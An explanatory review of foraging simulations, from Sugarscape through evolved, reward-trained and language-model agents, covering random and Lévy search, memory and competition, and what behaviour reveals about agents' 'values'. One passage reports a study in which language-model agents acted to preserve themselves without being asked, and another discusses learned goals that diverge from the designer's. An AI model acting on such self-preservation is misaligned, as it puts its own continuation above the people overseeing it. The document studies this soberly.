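# Foraging and Competition Among Simple Agents in Two-Dimensional Worlds, and What Their Behaviour Shows About Their Values

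## How a foraging simulation works, and what "values" can mean in it

A foraging simulation is a computer program in which simple agents move around a map, find food and eat it. An agent is a program with a position on the map. At each step, it senses only its immediate surroundings and chooses a move. The map is usually a two-dimensional grid. Each agent uses stored energy to stay alive, and food grows back after an agent eats it. Two agents cannot occupy the same cell, a rule called a collision constraint, so one agent can block another.

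Social scientists have built such worlds to study how inequality or migration comes about, and machine-learning researchers have built them to see what behaviour evolution or training will produce. People who watch the agents tend to describe them with words for human character, such as greedy, aggressive or altruistic. Whether those descriptions are informative depends first on how the agents work.

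### One move in Sugarscape

The model case is Sugarscape, a simulated society that Epstein and Axtell (1996) used in *Growing Artificial Societies* to study how group behaviour arises from simple individual rules. Its agents live on a landscape with one resource, sugar. In the later version described in the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science's guide, *Complex Systems-Sugarscape*, the grid has 51 by 51 cells, and the richest cells hold four units of sugar. Each agent starts with 5 to 25 units, can see 1 to 6 cells, and burns 1 to 4 units per step, a rate called its metabolism.

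Two rules run this world. Under the growback rule, every cell regains one unit per step until it reaches its own fixed capacity. Under the movement rule, each agent on its turn does the following:

1. It looks north, south, east and west, as far as its vision reaches.
2. It picks the unoccupied cell with the most sugar, and the nearest one if several tie.
3. It moves there and eats all the sugar.
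4. It pays its metabolism, and dies if its store has fallen to zero.

For example, an agent with a vision of 3, a metabolism of 2 and 10 units of sugar in store stands on an empty cell. The cell two to the east holds 4 units, but another agent occupies it. The cell three to the north and the cell directly south hold 3 units each. The rule excludes occupied cells and breaks ties in favour of the nearer cell, so the agent goes south. It eats 3 units, uses 2 and ends the step with 11. Four units in a diagonally adjacent cell would have made no difference, since the agent cannot see diagonally. Without any food, it would have died on the fifth step.

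Small details of the rule affect competition. Kehoe (2015), in *The Specification of Sugarscape*, rewrote the whole model in a formal language and points out that agents move instantly to their destination without passing through the cells in between. An agent can therefore keep another out of the cell it occupies, but cannot block access to the cells behind it. The order of moves also matters. The original program activates agents one at a time in random order, so two agents never try to take the same cell at once. Epstein and Axtell noted that simultaneous movement would need an extra rule for such conflicts, and Kehoe found no guidance on what that rule should be.

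In the grid world of *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), if two agents try to enter the same free cell, the simulation cancels both moves. In Sugarscape, the agent that happens to act first takes the sugar and the other looks elsewhere. Neither world lets two agents share a cell, but the penalty for competing over one is different.

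Ecologists' terms help to keep such effects apart. Exploitation competition is harm done to others only by eating food they could have eaten. Interference competition is harm done directly, by blocking, displacing or attacking. The basic Sugarscape agent competes mostly by eating, and interferes only by standing where it stands. (An optional combat rule lets agents kill members of another tribe and take their sugar.)

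The agent also has no memory. It compares what it can see and takes the best. This differs from memory-based search, which uses stored information about places visited or food found, and from random search, which draws movements from a probability distribution without using past finds.

### Patterns that no one wrote

When an agent reaches a rich cell near the top of a sugar hill, it eats all the sugar there, then leaves because it can see more elsewhere. The sugar regrows towards the cell's capacity until an agent harvests it again. The movement rule contains no term for sparing a cell, but the pattern resembles husbandry, and the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science describes the resulting harvest as near-optimal.

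In another run, the agents start in a dense cluster in the bottom left corner. They cross the map in diagonal waves, although no agent can move diagonally. The waves do not form with only about 100 agents.

Epstein and Axtell used the word "emergent" for such cases and defined it narrowly, as "stable macroscopic patterns arising from local interaction of agents". They refused to apply it to whatever surprises the researcher, asking "Surprising to whom?" Epstein (2006), in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, later doubted the word altogether, because philosophers of the 1920s had used it for things that no one could explain even in principle. By contrast, he argues, every run of a program amounts to a deduction from its rules and starting state, so any pattern it generates follows from them.

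Behaviour can therefore be both emergent and designed, as the diagonal waves are. It is emergent if no one explicitly wrote the pattern into the agents and it arises from rules, selection or training in the environment. It is designed if the designer's choice of rules, objective, available actions and environment fully explains it.

### Where a policy comes from

A policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps what an agent senses and remembers to its next action. In Sugarscape, a person wrote the policy, and anyone can read it. A reader who also has the map can predict what a single agent will do, except when there is a tie, so emergence can occur only at the level of the group. Later researchers added ethical rules to Sugarscape agents, but people still wrote those policies.

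In an evolved world, the policy comes from mutation and selection rather than from a programmer. Each agent in the world of Bejjani and colleagues has a small neural network that turns sensor readings into an action, using about 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers. The first generation's connection weights are random. An agent that gathers enough resources can copy itself, and the copy inherits its parent's numbers with a little random noise. Networks that keep their agents alive and reproducing become common, and the rest disappear.

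Here "emergent" refers to what individual agents do. The researchers saw agents prey on one another, though they had written no rule for hunting. They had, however, written an attack action that kills every agent in the nine cells ahead, and a rule that a dead agent's resources drop to the ground, where the killer can eat them.

Reward training adjusts an agent's network towards actions that lead to more points. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents on a game called Gathering. An agent earns one point for each apple. It can also fire a beam, and two hits temporarily remove a rival from the game, but this earns no points. An emergent behaviour here is a habit that is not directly rewarded, such as how often an agent fires.

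Skills can also appear at unplanned times. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes reward-trained foragers that stayed near their starting point early in training, then abruptly switched to long journeys after about 20,000 iterations. The standard reward curves showed only part of the change.

When the agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, its policy comes largely from earlier training on human text. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed several commercial models in a Sugarscape-style world. A written prompt described the surroundings and the possible actions, and the model replied with its choice. The prompt did not include survival as a goal, and "emergent" here means only that something was not in the prompt. This is a weaker claim than in the other worlds, because the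 models had already learned from human writing about hunger, combat and sharing.

The four worlds also differ in what an agent can sense and remember:

| World | Field of view | Cost of living | Memory | What shapes the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugarscape | 1 to 6 cells in four directions | 1 to 4 sugar per step | None | A programmer |
| Bejjani and colleagues | Up to a 7 × 7 patch | A little energy and water per action | None | Mutation, reproduction and death |
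| Leibo and colleagues | 15 cells ahead, 10 to either side | None | None during play | Points for apples |
| Masumori and Ikegami | 5 × 5 patch | 2 energy to move, 1 to stay | Notes kept for three steps | Training on text, then the prompt |

These limits rule out some strategies before selection or training begins. An agent without memory cannot remember where it found food and return there, however useful that would be.

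### Four things that people call values

Writers on these systems use "value" for at least four different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The **designer's objective** is the quantity that selection or training raises, such as offspring or reward. The agent doesn't have to represent it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimized *for*, its purpose, from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in because a person searched for a shape that would. The cap itself doesn't search for anything.

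An evolved forager may relate to offspring in the same way. In the simulation by Bejjani and colleagues, selection favours whatever leaves more copies, although the agents' code contains no reward and the paper describes them as having no objective. The basic Sugarscape agent lacks an objective even in this sense, because no process improves its policy.

An agent's "values" can mean a number inside it that ranks its options. Sugarscape's movement rule ranks cells by their "welfare", which, with one resource, is the amount of sugar. When the designer switches on pollution, welfare becomes sugar divided by one plus pollution, and this division alone makes the agent appear to prefer clean ground. For example, a cell with 4 units of sugar and 3 of pollution scores 1, while a clean cell with 2 units of sugar scores 2, so the agent goes to the clean one.

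The reward-trained agents in Gathering store something more elaborate, a Q-value for each available action. It estimates the points that will follow from that action, with later points counting for less:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r is the reward at each step, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a discount rate. Leibo and colleagues set γ at 0.99, so an apple ten steps away is worth about 0.90 of an apple now. This is a forecast of reward, and it contains no judgement that apples are good or that taking them from a rival is bad.

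Some researchers build agents around named values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model starts from an explicit list of values and a "grounding function" that gives each one a computable meaning. An agent's value system combines these values according to how much each matters to that agent. The paper presents this as a way to represent the outcomes of human deliberation, and does not assume that people reason this way. A Q-value has no such list behind it, so anyone who reads one as "the agent values food over peace" is adding the named values afterwards.

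**A goal shown in behaviour.** A goal is an outcome that an agent's behaviour tends to bring about even when circumstances change. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. During training, "go to doors" and "go to red things" produce the same behaviour. We can tell which goal the agent has learned only by testing it in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

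Sugarscape offers a similar test. Its agents go to the most sugar they can see, which keeps many of them alive under ordinary conditions. Kremer-Herman and Gupta (2023), in *Replacing Sugarscape*, a modern rebuilding of the program, write that the agents are "born inherently greedy" and that their "sole aim is to live as long as possible". This describes the agents well enough in ordinary runs, but not when sugar grows back completely at every step. According to the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science, agents then settle along the borders between poorer and richer ground, and some on the poorer levels starve. The starving agents can't see a better cell, so the rule gives them no reason to move. An agent that aimed to live as long as possible would wander, because staying put means certain death and wandering offers a chance of survival.

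"Greedy" fits better, at least in the programmer's sense of taking the best immediate option, but these agents have no character for the word to describe.

**Moral values** are commitments about how others ought to be treated, not just any goals an agent pursues. Heylighen (2026) notes in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that this is what people commonly mean by "values", but defines the word more broadly as "systematic preferences", or criteria for ranking some options above others. A Sugarscape agent that always picks 4 units over 3 has a value in the broad sense but not the moral one, because it takes account of other agents only as occupied cells. Much of the disagreement over simple agents arises when people use evidence of systematic preferences to draw conclusions about moral values.

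### Two readings of a strategy

On one reading, an agent's strategy is evidence about the agent itself. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on text embedded survival-oriented habits in the models they tested, because several acted to preserve themselves even though the prompts did not ask for survival. The inference is strongest when different agents behave differently in the same world under the same prompt, because the world cannot explain the difference.

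The opposing reading is that strategies reflect only what designers and environments put there. Heylighen recently made a general argument for this view, though he writes about AI systems based on language models rather than grid worlds. He argues that living things must keep drawing in resources or die, and that natural selection has turned this need into internal drives. AI systems arose through selection for usefulness to people, so in his terms they have "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values".

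A separate reason for caution, from Epstein's work, is that different sets of individual rules can generate the same overall pattern, so the pattern alone does not identify the rules. In a later essay, *Inverse Generative Social Science*, Epstein (2023) also attacks economists' habit of explaining people's conduct by saying they act "as if" they were optimizing. He observes that a falling rock conforms to Newton's equations without solving them.

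Heylighen's criteria are easier to apply to chatbots than to foragers. An evolved forager faces selection for survival and reproduction, and it dies when its resources run out. But it lacks self-production, the constant rebuilding of its own parts, which Heylighen considers the root of value in organisms. The simulator maintains its body, and its hunger is a number that falls. Such an agent could count as having values if value originates in the struggle to stay alive, but not if value requires a living body.

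Showing that a disposition came from the design does not settle whether the agent holds it as a value. On Heylighen's own account, human values came from evolution, and people still hold them. Behaviour that persists when circumstances change is more useful evidence. If an agent attacks only where food is short and attacking benefits it, the designer's choices may fully explain the attacks. If it keeps attacking after the designer has removed the benefit, or if another agent in the same position never attacks, the explanation has to include something about the agent itself, though that could still be only a habit.

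## Random search and memory: what theory and simulation say about a lone forager

A short-sighted agent spends much of its time with no food in view. It must then either move at random or use a record of earlier finds to choose its next move. Physicists and ecologists have studied this choice mainly for a single searcher, because without rivals any difference in success comes from the search rule and the landscape.

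### Searching without a map

The most basic movement rule is the simple random walk. On a grid, the agent steps to one of the four neighbouring cells with equal probability. In continuous space, it turns by a random angle, with all angles equally likely, as in the early models that *Effect of sampling on the descriptive distributions of correlated random walks* describes. After n steps, the agent's typical distance from its start is only √n, so it needs about 100 steps to get 10 cells away and about 10,000 to get 100 cells away. It spends much of that time on cells it has already searched.

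In a correlated random walk, the agent tends to keep its heading, which wastes less effort. Its turning angles cluster around zero, often following the von Mises distribution, a bell-shaped curve wrapped around a circle:

ψ(α) = e^(κ cos α) / (2π I₀(κ))

Here ψ(α) is the probability density of turning by the angle α, and I₀(κ) makes the density integrate to one. *Mechanistic modelling of COVID-19 and the impact of lockdowns* uses the same walk to model the movement of people, with κ measuring how strongly the walker persists in one direction. The walk is a simple random walk when κ is zero and almost a straight line when κ is very large.

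The Lévy walk varies the length of the straight stretches. Caramês, Matos and colleagues (2026), in *Lévy walkers inside spherical shells with absorbing boundaries*, set out the rule:

1. If food lies within sight, the searcher goes straight to the nearest item.
2. If not, it picks a random direction and draws a length ℓ from a distribution whose tail follows a power law, p(ℓ) ~ ℓ^(−μ).
3. It walks that distance while looking for food. When it sees some or reaches the end, it starts again.

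The exponent μ determines how common long stretches are. If the shortest stretch is 1 unit and μ is 2, one stretch in ten is longer than 10 units and one in a hundred is longer than 100. If μ is 3, those fractions fall to one in a hundred and one in ten thousand. Nolting, Hinkelman and colleagues (2015), in *Composite random search strategies based on non-directional sensory cues*, treat these walks as a spectrum. As μ falls towards 1, the path approaches a straight line, and at 3 it behaves like Brownian motion, the jitter of a particle suspended in water.

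Fast motion usually degrades perception, as the review *Intermittent search strategies* (2011) points out, so some searchers cannot travel and look at the same time. They can use intermittent search, alternating between a slow phase in which they can detect food and a fast phase in which they move in a straight line in a random direction and detect nothing. The searcher must balance time wasted scanning empty ground against the risk of passing food undetected. Bénichou, Loverdo and colleagues calculated how to divide time between the phases to find a target fastest in two dimensions, for targets that a searcher can find only once, in *Bidimensional intermittent search processes*.

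Area-restricted search also has two modes, but here finding food triggers the switch to short moves and frequent turns. If the agent goes without food for a fixed "giving-up time", it returns to long, fairly straight moves. This works well where food grows in clusters, because finding one item suggests that more is nearby.

Nolting and colleagues tested how well a recent meal signals that more food is nearby. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 food items scattered in clusters, some foragers used a giving-up time, while others searched intensively wherever something like a scent was strong enough. The scent did not indicate direction, yet the foragers that used it found food more efficiently on every landscape. A recent meal is therefore a usable signal, but less effective than scent.

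This kind of switching needs only a very simple mechanism. Fedosov, Yakimenko and Stepanov (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence*, built agents from a few untrained oscillators that respond to food over different time windows. With three or more oscillators, an agent spirals outward through empty space and starts tracking food when it meets some. These agents ate 3.2 times as much as agents with a single oscillator. They have no map, and nothing in them represents food as something to want, though an observer might call them curious.

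### The Lévy foraging hypothesis and its critics

In 1999, the physicist Gandhimohan Viswanathan and colleagues calculated that a Lévy walk with μ = 2, the inverse-square walk, finds the most food per unit of time under certain conditions. The Lévy foraging hypothesis holds that natural selection should have produced animals that use such walks because they are efficient. Researchers have reported Lévy-like paths in sharks, albatrosses, insects and people.

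The conditions are strict. Food must be sparse, randomly placed and revisitable, meaning that it reappears in the same spot after the forager finds it. *Lévy Flight Foraging Hypothesis-based Autonomous Memoryless Search Under Sparse Rewards* (Papachristos and Alexis, 2018), which applies the idea to flying robots, adds that the searcher must have no memory of places visited and no drift in its movement. If eating destroys the food, the best strategy is to travel in a straight line, because any turn risks leading the forager back to ground it has already emptied.

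The argument for μ = 2 is that this inverse-square walk is a compromise between missing nearby food and searching the same ground repeatedly. Just after a find, the nearest food is the item the forager has left behind, which has already reappeared. A forager with μ well below 2 often leaves on such a long stretch that it misses that item, while one with μ well above 2 takes many short steps and loses time going over the same ground.

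Levernier, Textor and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse square Lévy walks are not optimal search strategies for d≥2*, showed that this reasoning holds on a line but not, in general, on a plane. They calculated how the capture rate η depends on the density of food ρ when food is very sparse:

- In one dimension, η is proportional to ρ^((3−μ)/2) for μ below 2, and to ρ^((μ−1)/2) for μ between 2 and 3.
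- In two or more dimensions, η is proportional to ρ, whatever the value of μ.

On a line with one food item per 10,000 units, the food density ρ is 0.0001. An inverse-square walker finds food at a rate that scales as √ρ, or 0.01, while a nearly Brownian walker's rate scales as ρ. Leaving constants aside, the inverse-square walker finds food a hundred times faster, and its advantage grows as food gets rarer. On a plane, both rates fall in proportion to density, so changing μ brings only a limited gain. The best value of μ also depends on details such as how far from the last item the search restarts. In the simulations, small changes to such details could make almost any exponent the best one, except those near the Brownian end.

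Caramês and colleagues defend the original result by studying one special case. They replace the landscape with a ring whose inner edge represents the item just found and whose outer edge represents all other food. As the forager's starting point approaches the inner edge, the curve of that edge stops mattering and the problem becomes one-dimensional. The inverse-square walk then outperforms other walks by an arbitrarily large margin.

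Levernier and colleagues had already found that μ = 2 is best on a plane when the search restarts right beside the last item and the typical step is much smaller than the detection range. The two sides agree on this case and dispute how often it occurs. Caramês and colleagues call it the most important one in real applications. However, much of the walker's success there comes from finding the same item again almost at once, an advantage that disappears in a grid world where an eaten cell stays empty for many steps.

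*Intermittent Inverse-Square Lévy Walks are Optimal for Finding Targets of All Sizes* (Guinard and Korman, 2020) gives a separate argument for the same exponent that doesn't rely on food reappearing. Guinard and Korman proved that, for a searcher that detects targets only intermittently in a finite two-dimensional area, the inverse-square walk finds sparse targets of any size and shape efficiently, whereas every other Lévy walk of this kind does badly with either large targets or small ones. This supports μ = 2 as a safe choice for a searcher that doesn't know what size of target to expect, but it doesn't show that μ = 2 is the fastest rule for food items of one known size.

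Biologists also struggle to identify a Lévy walker from its path, because a path is only weak evidence of the rule that produced it. Many short moves and a few long ones can come from a power law or from a mixture of two ordinary distributions. *Development of swarm behavior in artificial learning agents* defines such a mixture, in which the agent draws from a short-step mode with some probability and otherwise from a long-step mode. The environment can also produce the pattern, for instance if prey is unevenly spaced. In *Movement patterns of Tenebrio beetles*, Reynolds, Leprêtre and Bohan (2013) studied beetles in featureless arenas and concluded that correlated random walks belong to the Lévy family, so the two are complementary descriptions of the same data.

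### Letting evolution choose the step lengths

One way around this problem is to let a search rule evolve without specifying its shape in advance. Bhandari, Yazidi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evolutionary foraging in grids*, using wrap-around grids with sides of 211, 503 and 1,009 cells. Food was either spread evenly or clustered to one of five degrees, and it did not grow back during an agent's lifetime of 8,000 moves.

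Each agent inherited three lists of 30 numbers, for step lengths, speeds and turning angles, and drew one entry from each list when it had to decide on a move. Selection could therefore favour any mixture of short and long steps. Populations of 40 agents evolved for 1,500 generations under this measure of fitness:

F = E/(E + Q) × V/(V + R)

E is the energy eaten, Q the energy used to move, V the number of different cells visited and R the number of revisits. For example, an agent that eats 4,000 units of energy and uses 4,000 to move scores 0.5 on the first term. If it visits 7,200 new cells and makes 800 revisits, it scores 0.9 on the second, so its fitness is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

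Within 200 generations, the step lengths had shifted from evenly spread to mostly short, with a few long ones. The researchers then fitted an intermittent-search model and a Lévy-walk model to the paths of the best agents. They compared the models using the average squared displacement and the average fourth power of displacement, the latter being more sensitive to rare long moves.

Intermittent search fitted the paths better than the Lévy walk in every landscape and at every grid size. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, intermittent search scored at least 0.998, while the Lévy walk scored between 0.89 and 0.984. Intermittent search also fitted better in all 30 independent runs on the 503-cell grid, five in each of the six landscapes. The gap was widest where food was most clustered. Both models described the paths well where food was widely dispersed.

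The second term of the fitness formula penalises revisits, so the designers may have built in the exploration. Bhandari and colleagues tested this by evolving new agents without that term. These agents kept 95 to 100 per cent of the original coverage efficiency, and intermittent search still fitted better. Avoiding cells already emptied is evidently useful even when the formula doesn't reward it directly.

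A more serious limitation is how far the agents could sense food. At half of its decisions, on average, an agent scanned a square reaching 60 cells in each direction and headed for the nearest food if there was any. In the main experiments, about 15 per cent of cells held food when it was evenly spread, so a full square of 14,641 cells would contain roughly 2,200 items at the start. The Lévy hypothesis concerns food that is rare and out of sight. Bhandari and colleagues found the same preference at densities as low as 0.5 per cent, but they did only one run per landscape, and a full square would still hold about 70 items. When they switched the scan off in agents that had already evolved, intermittent search still fitted better on average, but they did not evolve any agents without the scan.

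The study is good evidence that a mixture of local search and relocation evolves where food runs out and agents can see some of it. The experiment did not test these agents against Lévy walkers, so the better fit doesn't mean that the agents would find more food.

### How long to stay

An agent that gives up on an area after a certain time already uses a small memory, a count of the steps since its last meal. Chupeau, Bénichou and Redner (2016), in *Search in Patchy Media*, asked what the limit on that count should be. In their model, every cell of a patch starts with one unit of food. The forager walks at random, eats whatever it finds and leaves after G steps in a row without food. It then needs Z steps to reach a fresh patch. Over a long time, the average intake is

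food per step = f / (T + Z)

where f is the average amount eaten in a patch and T the average time spent there. In one dimension, T grows in proportion to G, but f grows only as the square root of G, because the forager spends more and more time crossing ground it has emptied. The best policy is to spend as long in each patch, on average, as on the journey between patches.

A simplified case, in which T equals G and f equals √G, shows why. If the journey takes 100 steps, staying 100 steps yields 10 units in 200 steps, or 0.05 per step. Staying 25 steps yields 5 units in 125 steps, and staying 400 yields 20 units in 500, both of which are 0.04 per step.

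The rule still holds when the density of food in the patches changes, and even when the forager leaves at random moments, provided its average stay is right. In two dimensions, where a random walker crosses its own path less often, Chupeau and colleagues found by simulation that the forager does better to stay somewhat longer than the journey takes.

### What one remembered cell is worth

An agent that remembers where it found food, and not only when it last ate, can go back there. The benefit depends on how long the agent would otherwise take to find food.

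Take a wrap-around grid of 20 by 20 cells with exactly one food cell. The agent sees only the cell it occupies, starts at random and makes a simple random walk. Li, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Reaction Time for Trimolecular Reactions in Compartment-based Reaction-Diffusion Models*, who needed to know how long molecules take to meet, quote a theorem by the physicist Elliott Montroll for this case. On a grid of N cells, the expected number of steps is approximately

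S = N[(1/π) ln N + 0.1951]

For N = 400, N × ((ln N)/π + 0.195) is about 841 steps. Zhang, Tan and Krishnamachari (2014), in *On the Meeting Time for Two Random Walks on a Regular Graph*, found the same kind of growth for two walkers trying to meet on a wrap-around grid.

By the same theorem, even an agent that starts next to the food takes an average of N − 1, or 399, steps to reach it. The agent has a one-in-four chance of stepping onto the food immediately, but if it misses, it may wander for thousands of steps.

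An agent that remembers the cell can walk straight there. On this grid, two random cells are on average 5 columns and 5 rows apart, so the trip takes about 10 steps.

The memory may be out of date, however. Let p be the probability that the food is still in the remembered cell, and d the distance to it. The agent can search at once, at an expected cost of S steps. Or it can go back first, which costs d steps, plus a full search if the food has gone:

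expected cost of returning = d + (1 − p)S

This is less than S whenever p is greater than d/S. With d = 10 and S = 841, the threshold is about 1.2 per cent. At p = 0.5, returning takes 430 steps on average instead of 841. At p = 0.01, it takes 843, so the agent would do slightly better ignoring its memory.

The calculation assumes that:

- every step costs the same, and the agent cannot starve on the way;
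- the agent knows exactly where it is and where the remembered cell is;
- nothing blocks its path;
- food that has left the remembered cell is equally likely to be anywhere else;
- no rival can get there first, which would lower p.

The threshold is low partly because a simple random walk searches inefficiently. An agent that swept the grid row by row would cover all 400 cells in 399 steps and find the food after about 200 on average, so its threshold would be 5 per cent. A larger world lowers the threshold. On a 40 by 40 grid, a random search takes about 4,070 steps and the average trip only 20, so returning is worthwhile if p exceeds about 0.5 per cent.

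By the same reasoning, a memory of where food was stops being worth acting on after a while. If the food has a 1 per cent chance of moving at each step, the probability that it has stayed put for t steps is 0.99^t. On the smaller grid, this falls below the threshold after about 440 steps for the random walker and about 300 for the agent that sweeps. Returning repeatedly to a place where it once ate can be worthwhile for an agent on average even when nine trips in ten fail, though the habit may look like attachment to the place.

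### Remembering and planning in a changing world

Real trips rarely meet all these assumptions. *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) relaxes several of them. Its agent forages on a walled 15 by 15 grid with barriers on 30 per cent of the cells. Each day it starts in the centre and must reach food in one corner. Overnight, about 10 per cent of the barriers move. The agent senses only the four adjacent cells and works out its position by counting its own moves. About 2 per cent of these moves go wrong, so its estimate drifts.

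The simplest strategy was a random walk. A "biased" version avoided stepping straight back, and a "greedy" one followed a smell-like cue that indicated which moves led closer to the food. The "least-visited" strategy counted visits to each cell during the day and moved to the neighbouring cell with the fewest visits. The "path" strategy repeated the previous day's route.

The most elaborate strategy recorded whether each cell the agent had sensed held food, a barrier or nothing, and kept these records for up to five days. It also learned how reliable records of each age were. With barriers changing at this rate, for instance, one seen yesterday would still be there about nine times in ten. The program used these probabilities to draw a likely map and plan a route, and it planned again if a barrier blocked the way. When the agent had no information about where food was, it switched to another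 strategy, usually least-visited.

The researchers ran each combination in 50 worlds for 20 days:

| Strategy | What it uses | Average steps to food |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 1,965 |
| Biased random | Its last move | 536 |
| Least-visited | Visit counts for the day | 250 |
| Path + least-visited | The previous day's route | 209 |
| Greedy + biased random | Smell and its last move | 200 |
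| Greedy + least-visited | Smell and visit counts | 99 |
| Map + least-visited | Up to five days of records | 80 |
| Perfect knowledge | The true map | 15.5 |

The formula above gives only about 430 steps for a wrap-around grid of this size, which is too low for the random walk here. Walls, barriers and a target in a corner make the search more than four times as long. The largest single improvement came from remembering the last move and not stepping back, which removed nearly three-quarters of the steps.

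The map's average of 80 steps includes the first day, when the agent had nothing to remember. Excluding the early days of searching lowers the average to 50. As Madani and colleagues enlarged the grid or added barriers, the map's advantage over greedy search with biased random moves grew to more than thirtyfold when movement was free of errors. The break-even calculation also predicts that the advantage grows, because a correct memory is more valuable when the search is longer. However, the comparison counts only steps, not the resources used for storage and planning.

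An agent's performance depends on what it remembers as well as how much. A stored path includes every detour the agent made when it first found the food. In worlds without change or movement errors, agents using the path strategy took 28 to 45 steps on average, depending on the number of barriers. Agents with a map needed 14 to 16, because they could combine observations from different trips into a shorter route.

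### When memory misleads

Madani and colleagues found two ways in which having a memory can become worse than having none. The first is that the agent loses track of where it is. Each movement error shifts its estimate of its own position, so it records what it sees in the wrong cell and later plans a route from an inaccurate map. As errors became more frequent, agents using a map lost their advantage and eventually did worse than those following a smell. Larger grids help an agent with an accurate memory but harm one that is often lost, because errors add up over a longer journey.

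The second is for the food to move in a pattern that the memory is too short to capture. In one experiment the food alternated daily between two corners. An agent that remembered only the previous day took 178 steps on average, while an agent that followed a smell and had no memory of earlier days took about 160. Yesterday's corner was always the wrong one, so p was zero and every return trip wasted steps. An agent that remembered two days averaged 28 steps, because it could learn that the food was where it had been the day before yesterday.

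When the food rotated through four corners, two days of memory were not enough, and the agent took an average of 192 steps to reach it. With five days of memory, it took 33. When the food appeared in one of the four corners at random, longer memory helped much less. Even with ten days, the agent averaged 129 steps, because it could learn which corners to check but not which one to check first.

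## How rivals and collisions change which strategy wins

The break-even rule for memory assumed that no rival could reach the remembered food first. Suppose each rival independently has an even chance of eating the food before the agent returns. With one rival, the food is still there half the time. With six, the probability is 1.6 per cent, and with seven it is 0.8 per cent. On the 20 by 20 grid, returning saved steps only if that probability exceeded about 1.2 per cent. If finding other food takes as long as before, returning no longer saves steps once there are seven rivals, even though the agent remembers correctly where the food was.

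An agent's trip to food can fail because another agent has already taken the food, which is called exploitation competition, or because another agent blocks the way while the food is still there, which is called interference competition. In both cases, a strategy's success depends on what the other agents do and how many there are.

### Sharing two patches

A lone forager choosing between two patches should go to the richer one. When many foragers do this, the richer patch gets crowded and a newcomer may eat more in the poorer one. The ideal free distribution, which the ecologists Stephen Fretwell and Henry Lucas introduced in 1969, is the arrangement in which no forager could eat more by moving.

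For example, a rich patch supplies 12 units of food per step and a poor patch supplies 6. Nine agents share whatever their patch supplies:

| Agents in rich / poor patch | Intake of each in rich patch | Intake of each in poor patch | Does moving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 0 | 1.33 | – | Yes, to the poor patch (6) |
| 7 / 2 | 1.71 | 3 | Yes, to the poor patch (2) |
| 6 / 3 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 5 / 4 | 2.4 | 1.5 | Yes, to the rich patch (2) |

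The last column shows what an agent would get if it moved. With six agents in the rich patch and three in the poor one, the agents are distributed in proportion to the food and all eat equally well. An agent that left the rich patch would get 1.5 units, and one that left the poor patch would get 1.71.

*Mean Field Games and Ideal Free Distribution* describes this as a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The strategy that produces it is also evolutionarily stable, so a rare alternative cannot spread.

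The ideal free distribution arises when foragers observe the whole environment accurately, travel freely and share equally in local food, according to *Dynamical facilitation of the ideal free distribution in nonideal populations*. Tests in simulations and in the field have generally supported the theory, and researchers have also compared evolved agents with it, as in *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* (2011). But a typical grid world meets none of these three conditions. In Sugarscape, for example, an agent cannot compare patches beyond its view, other agents can block its way, and the agent occupying a cell eats all the food there.

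Small populations also depart from the ideal for the more trivial reason that their agents cannot always divide in the same ratio as the food. If a tenth agent joins the example, an exact two-to-one split is impossible, and the stable split is seven in the rich patch and three in the poor one. The agents in the poor patch then eat 2 units each, while the others eat 1.71. This difference comes only from the uneven division, not from better foraging.

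In one simulation study, researchers gave foragers different personalities to try to explain why too few animals use rich patches. Netz, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) argued in *Details matter when modelling the effects of animal personality* that faults in the study's program had led to wrong conclusions. They also raised concerns about how population size affects departures from the ideal free distribution.

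### Two agents and one food cell

The rule for collisions is one such detail. Agents 1 and 2 stand on opposite sides of a cell that contains food. They have the same policy, which is to step onto adjacent food. What happens next depends on the update rule, the part of the program that decides when each move takes effect:

- **Fixed order.** The program goes through its list of agents from the top at every step. Agent 1 moves in and eats, and agent 2 then finds the cell occupied. In 100 such meetings, agent 1 eats 100 times.
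- **Random order.** The agents take turns in a random order, as in Sugarscape, and each eats about 50 times.
- **Simultaneous moves with mutual blocking.** The program cancels both moves, as in the world of Bejjani and colleagues. If nothing else changes, both agents try again in vain until they starve.

Under the fixed order, agent 1 appears dominant only because of its place in the list. If the program adds newborn agents at the bottom, older agents will seem to dominate younger ones for the same reason. Reversing the list tests for this. If the other agent then appears dominant, the update rule produced the effect.

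The update rule can also change which policy is best. Suppose the contested cell holds 4 units of food, and each agent could instead take 1 unit from a cell of its own. Under the fixed order, agent 2 gets nothing by competing, so it should take the single unit. If evolution or training improves its policy, it will probably learn to step aside, and it will look submissive. Under the random order, competing yields 2 units on average, so both agents should always compete.

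Under mutual blocking, neither agent gets the food if both compete for it. If agent 1 competes with probability q, agent 2 can expect 4(1 − q) units from competing. This equals the 1 unit available elsewhere when q is 0.75. In one stable arrangement, therefore, both agents compete three-quarters of the time and collide in 56 per cent of their meetings. Each gets 1 unit on average, no more than if it had ignored the contested food.

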